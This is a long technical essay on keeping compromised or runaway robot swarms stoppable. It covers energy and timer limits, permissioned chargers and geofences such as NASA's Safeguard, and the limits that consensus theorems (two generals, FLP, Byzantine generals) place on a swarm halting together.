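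Supercapacitors make it easier to limit a robot's energy because the energy they store can be calculated from their voltage: E = ½CV². The CapBot's 240-farad array is full at 3 V, and the robot behaves unpredictably below 0.6 V. At constant power, charging the array to only about 2.2 V would halve the robot's running time. Liu and colleagues measured the robot's stored energy with an error of about 5% or less.

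A hardware timer sets a precise limit on running time. It starts at take-off, runs on its own clock and disconnects the battery from the motors when time runs out. Unlike a lease, it cannot be renewed. The autopilot needs an earlier deadline so that the robot can land before the power is cut. If a headwind delays the landing past the cutoff, the robot may crash.

The timer's relay involves the same design choice as the Army's kill switch. If the relay stays closed when the timer fails, the quadcopter will stop only when its battery runs out.

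A timer also stops a robot that saves its energy. Suppose a quadcopter uses 150 watts in flight and 0.1 watts asleep, and has 37.5 watt-hours of charge, enough for 15 minutes of flight. If it were compromised and landed to sleep for a week, it would use 16.8 watt-hours and could then fly for another eight minutes, or 5 km. To prevent this, the timer has to keep counting on the ground and stay expired after a restart or a battery change.

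Other robots can keep moving after their stored energy runs out. A fixed-wing drone that glides 15 m for every metre it drops can travel 6 km from a height of 400 m with its motor off. Solar power removes the energy limit as long as there is light. Liu and colleagues describe a solar robot, MilliMobile, that is only about a centimetre across and moves at 20 m an hour, so it would need 50 hours to cover a kilometre.

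### Swarms that recharge themselves

Swarm researchers usually treat limited battery life as a problem to solve. *Collective Energy Foraging of Robot Swarms and Robot Organisms* (2011) describes microrobots that run for about 75 minutes per charge and find their own docking slots. Each free slot sends out a signal. A robot that docks there blocks the signal with its body, so the others look elsewhere.

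*The Robotarium* (2016) describes a Georgia Tech laboratory where outside users can remotely program robots called GRITSBots. In runs of 140, 148 and 240 minutes, three robots kept working by returning to wireless chargers, 37 to 60 times each. The longest run was eight times the single-charge endurance that Liu and colleagues report for the robot. In 408 recharges, people had to step in three times because a robot's software had frozen. The battery therefore still limits how long a self-charging robot can run if its computer freezes, because the robot can't reach the charger, but not if the robot has lost its operator or come under an attacker's control.

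Robots can also take turns charging. In *Continuous Sculpting* (2024), ground robots held a shape for over 30 minutes while, every 12 seconds, one left for the charging station and another returned. Each robot visited the station four or five times.

The drone maker Bitcraze (2022) did something similar with nine small quadcopters and no central controller. Any drone that detects too few others in the air takes off, so another may launch when one drone's battery runs flat. After landing on its pad, a drone checks that it is charging. If it isn't, the software treats this as a missed landing and sends the drone up again to correct its position. By this logic, if an operator cut the power to the pads, landed drones would keep taking off until their batteries ran out.

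Nine chargers were just about enough to keep one of these drones flying, so charging took roughly eight times as long as flying. At that ratio, the hypothetical swarm could keep about 11 quadcopters in the air indefinitely. Rocking Robots' *Bitcraze's Crazyflie drones navigate crowds and each other at ERF 2026* (2026) describes a recent demonstration in which the drones still made all their decisions on board and found their way back to their pads.

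Some controllers put recharging ahead of the task. *Safe and Energy-Aware Multi-Robot Density Control via PDE-Constrained Optimization for Long-Duration Autonomy* (2026) makes sufficient energy a hard constraint. Four wheeled robots had to spread over a target area, and the one with the least charge, 24%, went to the charging zone first. Later, two robots moved around a third so that it could recharge, although the group's coverage got worse. In such a controller, a stop command would have to rank above the energy constraint, or a halted robot might set off for the charger.

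### Swapped and shared energy

Changing a battery is much quicker than charging it. *UAVs as Mobile Infrastructure* (2018) cites a working prototype of a station that replaces a landed drone's battery within 60 seconds. With 15 minutes of flight per battery, a drone could spend about 94% of its time in the air.

*Flying batteries* (2019) proposes a way for a drone to avoid landing altogether. A small quadcopter carrying a spare battery docks on the working drone in mid-air and powers it, then leaves when the spare is empty so that another can dock. The working drone uses its own battery only between visits. That battery still limits the flight, but the drone may stay in the air long past its normal flying time.

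Some robots can recharge each other. A CapBot can pass up to half its available charge to another in under 20 seconds, and can revive one that has run down. The older Evo-bot needed over two hours to transfer enough charge for 30 minutes of operation. Sharing adds no energy to the swarm, but it lets one robot run longer on charge from the others. If the 100 invented quadcopters could pool their charge without loss, one of them could in theory fly for 25 hours. The CapBot's firmware must close a switch before any current flows, so a latched stop could keep that switch open and prevent halted robots from charging one that is still running.

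*Energy Replenishment Strategies for Robot Swarms*, by Miyauchi, Talamali and colleagues, compares robots that travel to a base to recharge with robots that stay near their work while mobile chargers bring them energy. In simulations, six workers did about 17% more work when supplied by six mobile chargers, each with twice a worker's storage capacity. A swarm that recharges at a base is easier to stop, because every worker has to return to a known place where staff can catch it or withhold power.

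### Recharging only with permission

Switching off every charger again limits the robots to the energy left in their batteries, provided they have no other source. If the invented quadcopters' remaining flying times were spread evenly between zero and 15 minutes, half would run out within 7.5 minutes and all within 15, including the compromised members. But Bitcraze's drones use standard wireless chargers from IKEA, so a stray drone might find a compatible charger elsewhere. A special connector would make this harder.

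A more selective charger would supply power only after receiving a fresh, signed authorization from the operator. Each charge would then work like a long lease, allowing the robot to run until its battery was empty. The charger would check the authorization itself, outside the compromised robot's control. If the operator stopped sending authorizations, no robot would get another charge.

Published charging designs come close to denying power to robots that the operator wants stopped, but do not fully provide for it. *Scheduling and Securing Drone Charging System Using Particle Swarm Optimization* simulates 300 drones and 50 charging points, and uses a blockchain to verify charging transactions because some drones or stations may be fake. This protects against impostors, but a compromised swarm member can still present its own genuine credentials, so the charger must also check whether the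 operator still wants that robot to run. *Privacy-Preserving Attestation Scheme for Revocable UAV Charging Using Hybrid State Channels* (2023) does include revocation in its design.

*Security of EV-Charging Protocols* (2022) points out that an electric-car charger may be offline and that refusing power can strand a driver, so an operator may want to allow everyone a minimum charge. A runaway robot could keep going if chargers supplied power while offline or gave every robot a minimum charge. A charger meant to stop robots therefore has to refuse power when it can't verify permission, even though a network fault could then keep the whole swarm from recharging.

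### Land mines as a precedent

Land mines provide rare field evidence on machines that nobody can recall. The *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines* (1996), or Amended Protocol II to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, requires two mechanisms in antipersonnel mines that aircraft or artillery deliver:

- A self-destruct mechanism destroys the mine. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
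- Self-deactivation makes the mine inoperable through the "irreversible exhaustion" of an essential component, such as a battery. With both mechanisms, at most one in 1,000 activated mines may still function as a mine after 120 days.

The same limits apply to other antipersonnel mines used outside marked, guarded areas. If 10% of mines fail to self-destruct, the backup can fail in at most 1% of those to meet the 0.1% limit (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). If a single defect disabled both mechanisms in 0.2% of mines (a common-cause failure), the total would be twice the limit even if both mechanisms worked in every other mine.

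Field evidence on self-destructing mines is much worse than the official tests suggest. GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the US Congress's audit office on the 1991 Gulf War, cites Defense Department figures of 99.99% reliability for self-destruction and over 99.999% for self-deactivation. Tests of almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground left none live. With 95% confidence, that puts the failure rate of the combined mechanisms below about one in 22,000 under the test conditions.

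US forces reported using about 118,000 self-destructing mines in the war. At the claimed failure rate, about 12 should have failed to self-destruct, but a contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977. The Defense Department disputed the contractor's data, which contain an unexplained discrepancy. The contractor's count included 746 mines of one antitank type, but US forces reported firing only 432 of that type. Without them, the count is still 1,231, about a hundred times the number predicted for the whole war.

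Other military figures also make the 99.99% figure hard to believe. A 1998 Army field manual says that 2–5% of these mines fail to self-destruct as intended, and a 2000 Army study found dud rates of over 7% and over 10% for two versions of the antitank mine. Field manuals warn that sand, snow and hard surfaces reduce reliability. GAO notes that all US self-destructing mines had used the same basic design since 1970, so one weakness could affect every type.

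The Kuwait count is weak evidence of how well the battery backup works, because a mine that failed to self-destruct may have deactivated later. A deactivated mine still contains its explosive. Some of the contractor's staff believed they had seen mines explode without an apparent trigger more than a year after the war, possibly because of the heat.

Bomb-disposal teams wait 22 days before approaching mines whose longest self-destruct setting is 15 days, a safety margin of about 50% in case the mines self-destruct late. With the same margin, people would stay away from the hypothetical swarm for 22 or 23 minutes after its last possible recharge, but this wouldn't protect them from a quadcopter that had landed to save energy.

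The treaty pairs a quick active mechanism, which needs working parts, with a slow passive one, which needs only the loss of energy. A swarm can do the same with a timer and a battery. If 1% of the timers failed, an average of one quadcopter in 100 would keep flying until its battery ran out. The treaty's word "irreversible" matters because an empty rechargeable battery isn't a latched stop. Unless something prevents recharging, another robot or an unguarded charger can get the quadcopter flying again.

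## Geofences

With a full battery, a runaway quadcopter from the hypothetical swarm could come down anywhere in an area of 254 km². A geofence, a boundary stored in each robot, can reduce that area to a single field. Like a timer, a geofence needs no message from the operator, but it works only if the robot can determine its position.

### The on-board loop

Several times a second, the robot goes through four steps:

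1. It estimates its position and velocity, usually from satellite signals and motion sensors.
2. It tests whether that position is inside the stored polygon.
3. It predicts where it would end up if it began to stop now.
4. If that point is too close to the boundary or beyond it, the robot responds.

One way to do the polygon test is ray casting. The software draws a line outwards from the robot and counts how often it crosses the boundary. The robot is inside if the count is odd. Another way is to calculate the net turn an observer at the robot's position would make while watching a point travel once around the boundary. The net turn is a full circle if the robot is inside and zero if it is outside.

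The robot usually escalates its response, first warning the operator, then turning back, then landing, and finally cutting its motors. The Docklands drones used two of these steps, turning back and cutting the motors.

### How much room a stop needs

A robot has to start braking at a distance from the fence of at least

v × t + v²/(2a) + e

where v is its speed over the ground, t its reaction time, a its deceleration and e the error in its position. It covers v × t before it reacts. Braking then takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which gives the second term.

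A robot moving at 10 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 m/s², travels 5 m before it starts braking and 10 m while braking, for a total of 15 m. A position error of 3 m raises the total to 18 m. At 20 m/s, the robot travels 50 m before stopping, not including position error.

Cutting the motors takes more room than braking. A quadcopter that loses power at 10 m/s and a height of 50 m travels about 32 m before it hits the ground, so it needs 40 m with the same reaction time and position error. If it tried to brake 18 m from the fence and cut its motors only when braking failed, it would crash outside. The soft stop therefore has to begin more than 40 m from the fence, perhaps at 60 m. The fence would have to be 700 m on each side for the hypothetical swarm to spread over its 580 m square without triggering a response, which would enclose almost half as much area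 again.

### A fence outside the autopilot

Commercial drones typically run the geofence on the same processor and operating system as the autopilot, according to Young, Dill and colleagues in *SAFEGUARD*. If the autopilot freezes, the fence stops working too. NASA built Safeguard as a separate unit with its own position sensors. It needs no radio link and no data from the drone's other systems during flight, according to Moore, Balachandran and colleagues in *Testing Enabling Technologies for Safe UAS Urban Operations*. Safeguard is also much simpler than an autopilot, which let NASA check its boundary algorithms with mathematical proofs. Safeguard runs both of the polygon tests described above.

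Safeguard uses three boundaries. The drone must never cross the hard boundary. The terminate boundary is a distance ε inside it, where ε is the furthest the drone could travel after termination. The warning boundary is further inside, ρ × ε from the hard boundary, with ρ greater than 1. Both distances grow with the drone's speed. A warning goes to the autopilot, which can still turn the drone around. The terminate signal goes to a separate mechanism that can cut the motors or open a parachute.

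In one series of flights, Young and colleagues only recorded Safeguard's signals while a drone repeatedly crossed a boundary, and found no false alarms or missed detections. In another test, an octocopter flew towards a forbidden zone at 8 m/s. It reversed at the warning, resumed its flight plan, and reversed twice more. When the researchers simulated an autopilot that did not respond to the warning, Safeguard triggered a landing before the drone reached the zone.

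In *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report*, Geuther, Glaab and colleagues (2020) connected Safeguard to a small explosive wire cutter on the motors' power cable. The cutter weighs only a few ounces, whereas a relay able to carry the full motor current would have been large, heavy and possibly hot. Over 48 flights, they had Safeguard first switch on a light, then cut a spare wire, and finally cut the motor power of two drones.

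Both drones were meant to fly at the fence, but one headed there by accident. It surged upwards when it switched to automatic flight, and then its own fail-safe began an emergency landing without holding its position. The wind carried it towards the boundary at about 4.5 m/s while the safety pilot tried to regain control. Safeguard, an independent geofence, cut the power, and the drone fell inside the boundary.

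The other drone followed the plan and also fell inside. It travelled 15 m while falling from about 28 m, 3.1 m further than predicted by a simple calculation that ignored air resistance and wind. The drone that had drifted travelled 6.1 m further than predicted. The team concluded that a drone flying at 5 m/s and a height of 30 m needed about 21 m of horizontal distance to fall in a 15-knot tailwind, so they added a 10 m buffer to the simple calculation.

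Safeguard triggered ten terminations in these tests, counting the lights and spare wires. Ten successes in ten trials show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is above 74%. This is encouraging, but far from demonstrating the 99.9% reliability that US test ranges require of a termination system.

NASA's later tests covered more hazards but gave the autopilot a larger role. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes 115 flights over virtual buildings and crowds. In the last 54, the safety system could act on its own decisions. If Safeguard predicted that the drone would cross the fence if it lost all power and fell, the system ordered an immediate landing. The autopilot had to carry out that order, so Safeguard could detect a runaway drone independently but couldn't stop one whose autopilot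 had failed.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function acts before the robot gets into trouble, by limiting the commands that reach the motors. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state that is positive in the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. A filter then allows only commands for which

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The closer the robot gets to the edge, the more slowly h may fall. After t seconds, h is still at least its starting value times e^(−γt), which never reaches zero, so a robot that starts inside stays inside. When the requested command breaks the rule, the filter substitutes the closest one that satisfies it.

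For a quadcopter flying straight at a fence, a suitable function is h = d − v²/(2a), the distance to the fence minus the braking distance. If u is the quadcopter's acceleration towards the fence, the rule becomes

u ≤ a(γh/v − 1)

At 10 m/s, with a = 5 m/s² and γ = 1 per second, this gives:

| Distance to fence | h | What the filter allows |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 10 m | hold speed or brake |
| 15 m | 5 m | brake at 2.5 m/s² or harder |
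| 10 m | 0 | brake at the full 5 m/s² |

In *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022) made a version that runs on a 10-gram microcontroller. Finding the closest safe command takes too much computing for the chip, so they prepared a backup controller that brings the drone to a hover. The chip predicts 400 times a second what would happen if the backup took over. As the drone nears the fence, the chip blends more of the backup's commands into the pilot's.

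In one test, a pilot flew at a virtual wall at 104 km/h and kept trying to fly through it. The drone began braking 15 m from the wall and stopped 1.7 m short, an average deceleration of more than 3 g. The hypothetical quadcopter, braking at 5 m/s², would need over 80 m to stop from that speed. In another test, the pilot sent no commands at a height of 70 m, to simulate a lost radio link. The drone fell until the filter stopped it 1.8 m above the ground.

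The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The robot starts inside the safe set and knows its position and velocity.
- The equations describe its motion correctly, including any wind.
- Its motors can always deliver a command that keeps it inside.
- The hardware carries out the filter's commands, and updates come fast enough to treat them as continuous.

The proof doesn't show how often these assumptions hold. In the simulation of the wall test, the drone flew slightly faster and stopped only 0.12 m short of the line, so a modest position error would have put it across. Even with a proof, designers need a margin for such errors. The filter also sends its commands through the ordinary flight controller, so it can't restrain a drone whose flight controller has failed or been hijacked.

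Aeroplanes need a different safe set because they can't hover. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applies the method to them.

### What the rules require

European rules use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for riskier drone flights. JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities, developed the method, and its *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) makes containment a separate step. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, publishes the EU version in *AMC & GM to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

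The drone normally stays in its planned flight area. A contingency volume surrounds this area, and the drone can turn back or land there. If it leaves that volume, it should come down within a "ground risk buffer". The operator must also consider the people living beyond the buffer, out to the distance the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km. For the hypothetical quadcopter, the limit is 5 km, although a compromised one could fly 9 km.

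EASA sets three levels of containment. The level a drone needs depends on its size and speed, the evidence that it will stay under control, and how many people are nearby. Low containment is enough for a drone of up to 1 m flying below 25 m/s if the surrounding area averages fewer than 50,000 people per square kilometre and no outdoor crowd of 40,000 or more is within 1 km.

The British version, UK CAA's *COR*, gives these numerical criteria:

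| Containment | Chance of leaving the operational volume, per flight hour | Can a single failure take the drone beyond the ground buffer? |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 1 in 1,000 | no separate requirement |
| Medium | below 1 in 1,000 | no |
| High | below 1 in 10,000 | no |

An operator can instead meet the middle column's requirement by showing that certain single failures won't take the drone outside the volume. At every level, a drone that leaves the volume must immediately begin ending its flight.

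The ground buffer should normally be at least as wide as the maximum flying height. For the hypothetical quadcopter at 50 m, a buffer of that width covers the 32 m it would travel horizontally while falling. If it were flying at 20 m/s, it would travel 64 m and land beyond the buffer. A drone descending by parachute from 50 m at 5 m/s would also land beyond it in an 8 m/s wind, after drifting 80 m. The UK CAA warns that the rule may not be enough for aeroplanes and drones with parachutes.

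These rates apply to a single drone. The invented swarm accumulates 25 flight hours in 15 minutes, so at one exit per 1,000 flight hours, a drone would leave the volume in about one swarm flight in 40. According to DroneXL's *DCRO* (2025), SORA assumes that exit rate and a 10% chance that flight termination then fails. This gives one fly-away per 10,000 flight hours, or one per 400 swarm flights.

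DCRO, the Dutch trade association for professional drone operators, considers these assumptions far too pessimistic. Its *Probability of UAS Flyaway* (2025) estimates one exit per 100,000 hours, using data from its members and drone makers. Unmanned Airspace reports that the data cover more than 1.4 million flight hours, with about one fly-away per million. That rate would amount to only one or two fly-aways in the data, so the estimate is very uncertain. The association also has an interest in looser rules, and experienced crews flying established models may have fewer failures than an experimental swarm. Neither estimate covers how often an attacker would send a drone outside.

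#### DJI's change in 2025

An operator can't assume that a commercial drone will refuse to enter restricted airspace. On 13 January 2025, the Chinese manufacturer DJI turned its no-fly zones in the United States into "enhanced warning zones", after similar changes in the EU (DJI, 2025). Its app still displays a warning but no longer stops the flight, according to Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*. DJI began extending the change worldwide on 17 November, starting with consumer and enterprise drones (DroneDJ, 2025).

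DJI says its geofencing system was always meant to educate pilots, not to enforce the law, and that switching to warnings gives control back to operators. Warnings make sense when a pilot can respond to them, but they don't help once a swarm has stopped responding to its operator. The operator therefore has to install a fence beforehand that works without commands.

### How fences fail

Satellite navigation signals are weak by the time they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can jam them. A robot can still estimate its position from its motion sensors for a while, but the error grows quickly. If a sensor overstates acceleration by 0.05 m/s², the calculated position is off by 2.5 m after ten seconds and 90 m after a minute.

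The robot therefore has to stop while it still has a usable estimate of its position. The system that Ancel and colleagues tested orders a landing if the drone receives signals from too few satellites or its position becomes too uncertain. Geuther and colleagues' version of Safeguard terminates the flight if either of its two satellite position sources fails or if the two disagree too much. This keeps the drone inside the geofence, but it also stops some drones that would have stayed inside anyway. A jammer could bring down a whole swarm at once. Even without jamming, if each source had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing per flight, a swarm of 100 would lose a drone about every five flights.

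**Spoofing.** An attacker can also transmit false satellite signals that make the robot calculate the wrong position. If the false position drifts west at 1 m/s, a quadcopter trying to hover will fly east at 1 m/s to correct it. After five minutes it will be 300 m away, but its fence will still place it where it started. A second satellite receiver may not help, because both can receive the same false signals and calculate the same wrong position. Young and colleagues tested Safeguard with Locata, a positioning system that uses transmitters on the ground. A fence that compares the satellite and Locata positions could detect the deception, unless the attacker also imitates the ground transmitters.

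A swarm can also detect simple spoofing by comparing positions, provided the robots' own radios still work. A single transmitter broadcasting one set of false signals gives every receiver in range almost the same position, wherever the receiver is. If 100 quadcopters exchange positions and find that they all report the same spot, they can conclude that the signals are false. A more sophisticated attacker could evade this check by aiming different signals at different robots.

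**Wind.** The margin formula assumes that the robot can brake. In wind of 18.5 m/s, the peak at Docklands, a drone with a top airspeed of 15 m/s drifts downwind at 3.5 m/s even at full power, which takes it more than 3 km in 15 minutes. The only way to keep it inside the geofence is to land it or cut its motors early enough. Young and colleagues suggest planning for the forecast wind and forbidding take-off above a set wind speed.

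Even a perfect fence algorithm will enforce a misplaced boundary. In Orlando, the fence was set too close to the audience. Safeguard's designers followed aviation standards for checking the accuracy and origin of the boundary data and for detecting later changes. An independent fence does not help if the crew loads the same wrong map into both units. Before take-off, the crew could carry one robot to each corner of the real field and compare its position with the stored polygon.

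**Altered firmware.** A separate unit that accepts no data in flight is much harder for an attacker to reach than a fence inside the autopilot, but the attacker could still change the unit's files before take-off. The unit also needs its own way to cut the motors, because a compromised autopilot can ignore a command to land. Of the tests described here, only those with the wire cutter included one.

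Safeguard's reversal at the warning boundary works for one drone, but in a swarm it could send a drone into others behind it. The invented quadcopters are about 58 m apart if they fly in a grid. If one turns back at 10 m/s while the next is still approaching at the same speed, they meet in 2.9 seconds. Each needs 15 m to stop, so both must begin reacting within 1.4 seconds. Hovering at the fence or turning back at different heights would give them more room.

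A barrier function can include distances to neighbours as well as the fence. But a quadcopter between the boundary and an oncoming neighbour may have no command that satisfies both limits, and then the proof no longer applies. SORA doesn't yet cover collisions between drones. EASA expects operators to keep their own drones apart, and recommends that operators of drone displays look for faults that could affect many drones at once.

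### Confined but still moving

A geofence limits where a swarm can go but doesn't halt it. Robots that never reach the boundary carry on, and a robot that turns back at the boundary may resume its task, as NASA's octocopter did. The share of members halted, the measure used for the other stop functions, can stay at zero until the batteries run out.

Sometimes confinement is enough. If the hypothetical swarm flies over a closed field with nobody inside, a working geofence keeps it within 0.49 km², about 1/500 of the area one runaway could otherwise reach. The operator can then wait 15 minutes for the batteries to run out, as long as there are no chargers inside. A solid wall can confine wheeled robots without software or satellite signals. The UK CAA also accepts a tether for drones, though 100 tethered quadcopters crossing each other's paths would soon tangle.

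A geofence isn't enough if people are inside it, or if the robots' task is causing the harm. A crop-spraying swarm with the wrong chemical in its tanks can ruin the whole field without crossing the boundary. If a helicopter has to land in the field to collect an injured person, the crew can't wait for the robots' batteries to run out.

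## Stopping by agreement among the robots

When no operator is within reach, nobody outside a fenced-in swarm can order it to halt before its batteries run out. Suppose a swarm is searching a mine and a few robots detect explosive gas. The others are too far away to sense it, and the gas does not trigger their timers or boundary limits. They will halt only if the swarm has a rule that stops every robot when some of them report a hazard.

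Robots may also need to halt together. If four quadcopters carry a crate on ropes and one lands by itself, the crate tips and each of the other three has to lift a third more.

In computer science, consensus is the problem of getting separate machines to make the same decision. Many of the best-known results on it are impossibility proofs, so it matters which of them apply to a robot that only has to stop.

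### Buzz's barrier

The swarm language Buzz has a ready-made way of voting, called a barrier. It uses the shared table that Pinciroli and colleagues designed. St-Onge, Varadharajan and colleagues (2017), in *ROS and Buzz*, published the code, which works like this:

1. A robot that is ready to change its behaviour enters its vote in the table under its own number, then waits in a safe state such as hovering.
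2. At every step, it counts the entries in the table.
3. When the count reaches a threshold, normally the size of the swarm, the robot switches to the new behaviour. It also sets a "done" flag in the table, so that the others can follow without counting.
4. If the count is still too low after 600 steps (a minute, at ten steps a second), the robot goes back to what it was doing before.

A robot that fails before voting leaves the count one short. In the invented swarm, with a threshold of 100, the other 99 quadcopters would hover until the timeout and then resume their task. That suits a vote on starting a new task but not a vote on stopping, because one failed radio would set 99 halted robots moving again. A designer who used the barrier for stopping would have to make the robots land at the timeout.

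A robot can also time out just before the last vote arrives. It goes back to work, but its vote stays in its neighbours' tables because the published code never withdraws it. The other robots then count 100 votes and proceed as if every robot had stopped.

If a swarm of 100 robots splits into groups of 60 and 40 that can't exchange messages, neither group can halt when all 100 must agree. If 51 must agree, the 60 halt and the 40 keep flying. If the threshold is 40 or less, each group can halt by itself. A stop can use a much smaller quorum than the majority that databases often require. Databases need the majority to keep two separated groups from making conflicting decisions, and two groups that both decide to stop aren't in conflict.

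The barrier does not protect against a compromised member. The code counts entries without checking who wrote them, so one robot could vote in the name of all the others. It could also just set the "done" flag.

In the outdoor missions of St-Onge and colleagues, the robots used a barrier to wait until all of them had taken off. The first robot to join the formation took more than 150 seconds, most of it spent waiting for the others to take off and pass the barrier. Six simulated robots always reached agreement, even when they lost 90% of their packets. At that loss rate, however, only 70% of them on average completed the whole mission, and only half did in the worst run. With 48 simulated robots and no packet loss, the mission took over 200 seconds, including flight time.

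The 2017 paper compares the outdoor times with simulated ones and estimates that the real packet loss was between 75% and 90%. St-Onge and colleagues consider this estimate pessimistic because the simulations assumed a constant loss. Both sets of tests concern lost packets and provide little evidence about what happens when a robot fails or sends false messages during the vote.

### Why no exchange of messages gives certainty

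A robot that passes the barrier can't be sure that the others will. This is a version of the two generals problem, which Jim Gray described in 1978. Two generals must attack at the same time or lose, and they can communicate only by messengers the enemy may capture.

Suppose robots A and B are carrying a beam and must set it down together. A sends the message "set it down at noon". A can't detect whether the message arrived, so it waits for B to confirm. B can't detect whether its confirmation arrived, so it waits for A to confirm that, and so on.

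Halpern and Moses prove in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment* that no number of confirmations can guarantee that robots A and B stop together if messages can be lost. Suppose some scheme worked, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it did. The sender of the last message stops without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither robot may stop alone, the receiver must also stop whether or not the message arrives. The last message was therefore unnecessary, so the number wasn't the smallest. The number can't be zero either, because B wouldn't know that A wants to stop.

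The proof holds even when every message gets through, because the robots can't know in advance that every message will. *Common knowledge revisited* concludes that if a protocol never lets one general attack alone, neither general will ever attack.

The theorem rules out certainty but allows a high probability of success. A can send its message ten times and set the beam down at noon without waiting for a reply. If B has an independent one-in-four chance of missing each message, it misses all ten about once in a million attempts. But the Army's kill-switch tests suggested that all ten could be lost together if the signal is blocked.

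### Waiting for a robot that may be dead

Agreement can fail even if no messages are lost. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved this for a group of computers under the following assumptions:

- Every message arrives exactly once, but it may take any length of time.
- The computers may run at any speed and have no synchronized clocks, so they can't use timeouts.
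- At most one computer stops working, and the others can't tell whether it is dead or just slow.
- Nobody lies, and the programs make no random choices.

Under these conditions, no method can guarantee that the group ever reaches a decision.

The proof starts with sets of votes, some of which lead to "halt" and others to "carry on". If you change a "halt" set into a "carry on" set one vote at a time, at some point one robot's vote flips the result. If that robot dies before it sends anything, the others can't tell which way it voted, so they must decide the same way in both cases. In at least one of the two cases, then, the result depends not only on the votes but also on who dies or on the order in which messages arrive.

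The harder part of the proof shows that a badly timed delay can always move the group from one undecided state to another, even though every message eventually arrives. This can repeat without limit, so the group may never decide.

*Towards formal models and languages for verifiable Multi-Robot Systems* (De Nicola, Di Stefano and Inverso, 2018) connects this result to robots, which may take arbitrarily long to send or read a message. But most robots have clocks, and Fischer and colleagues write that their theorem doesn't make such problems unsolvable in practice. It shows that a working method must either make an extra assumption, such as a limit on delays, or offer a weaker guarantee, such as a decision with probability 1. Buzz's barrier uses a timeout to avoid endless waiting, but a robot that stops waiting may act differently from the rest.

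Robots that die before the vote begins are much less of a problem than robots that die during it. Fischer and colleagues give a method that always reaches agreement if more than half of the group is alive at the start and no robot dies during the vote. Under those conditions, a swarm of 100 could still agree with 49 members already dead.

### Members that lie

A compromised member can do more harm by sending its neighbours conflicting messages than by falling silent. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows that three members can't guarantee agreement if one of them does this and messages are unsigned.

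Suppose robot A gives orders to robots B and C. B receives "stop" from A, but C reports that A said "go". B can't tell whether C is misreporting the order or A gave two different orders. In the first case B has to obey A, so it must stop whenever A tells it to stop, whatever C reports. By the same reasoning, C must go whenever A tells it to go. If A gives them different orders, B therefore stops and C carries on.

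Without signatures, a group generally needs at least 3f + 1 members to withstand f Byzantine ones. A swarm therefore needs at least 16 robots to withstand five compromised ones, and a swarm of 100 could withstand up to 33. Loosening the timing doesn't lower this minimum, since Lamport and colleagues prove the same limit for generals who only have to attack within ten minutes of one another.

A swarm of 100 with five compromised members is well inside the limit, but the result assumes that every message arrives, that the receiver knows who sent it, and that a missing message can be detected. Lamport and colleagues' basic method also requires every member to be able to reach every other directly. The members repeat what they heard, then repeat what others told them, and so on. In that swarm, a single order would take more than 800 billion messages. Later methods need far fewer.

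When robots can reach only their neighbours, agreement also depends on how many separate routes connect them. Zhang, Fata and Sundaram (2012), in *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion*, cite a proof that F coordinated liars can prevent some kinds of agreement unless at least 2F + 1 separate routes connect every pair of members. The invented quadcopters have six neighbours each, so at most six separate routes can connect any pair, which would be enough for two liars but not for five.

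If the robots sign their orders, C can't forge an order from A, and B and C can detect conflicting orders from A by comparing them. Lamport and colleagues show that the honest robots can then agree however many liars there are, as long as their messages get through and the liars can't cut them off from one another.

### Halting at the same instant

Robots that agree to stop may still stop at different times. One of the earliest forms of this synchronization problem is the firing squad problem, in which a line of simple machines must switch to a "fire" state simultaneously after the machine at one end receives a signal.

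Faults make agreement harder. If a working robot asks all the others to begin, they receive the request at the same step, at least in the idealized network that theorists use. Coan, Dolev and colleagues (1985), in *Distributed Firing Squad Problem*, point out that a faulty robot may send its request to different members at different times. The others then need a way to get back in step. This matters because, according to *An Optimal Self-Stabilizing Firing Squad* (2009), one procedure may interfere with the next if some members have switched and others haven't.

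Burns and Lynch (1985), in *The Byzantine Firing Squad Problem*, distinguish a permissive version, in which faulty members may trigger the firing, from a strict version, in which they can't. Lynch recalls in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025) that their solution needed 3f + 1 members, which didn't surprise her because it used a standard Byzantine agreement method at every round.

*Near-Optimal Self-Stabilising Counting and Firing Squads* (Lenzen and Rybicki, 2016) defines the strict version by three conditions. All correct members fire in the same round. They fire only if some correct member has received a "go" signal. If at least f + 1 correct members receive the signal together, all correct members eventually fire. For a swarm, "go" would mean "I have seen a reason to halt" and "fire" would mean "halt now".

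Their method runs a series of votes:

1. Each robot keeps telling all the others whether it has received the signal.
2. A robot that hears this from at least f + 1 members will vote yes in the next vote, because at least one of them must be honest.
3. A shared pulse starts each vote in the same round for everyone.
4. The vote takes a fixed number of rounds. If the result is yes, every robot fires in the round when it ends.

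The method recovers even if a temporary fault has scrambled every robot's memory, including its count of the rounds. Until then, though, robots may fire for no reason, which in a swarm would mean false stops.

It is also slow for a swarm. A deterministic vote that withstands five faulty members takes at least six rounds, and the pulses must be further apart than that. With a pulse every seven rounds, the response could take up to 13 rounds. If all 100 robots could hear each other directly, 13 rounds would take 1.3 seconds at ten rounds a second. But a message needs at least 1.1 seconds to cross the invented swarm, so 13 rounds would take about 14 seconds, enough time for a quadcopter to fly 140 m.

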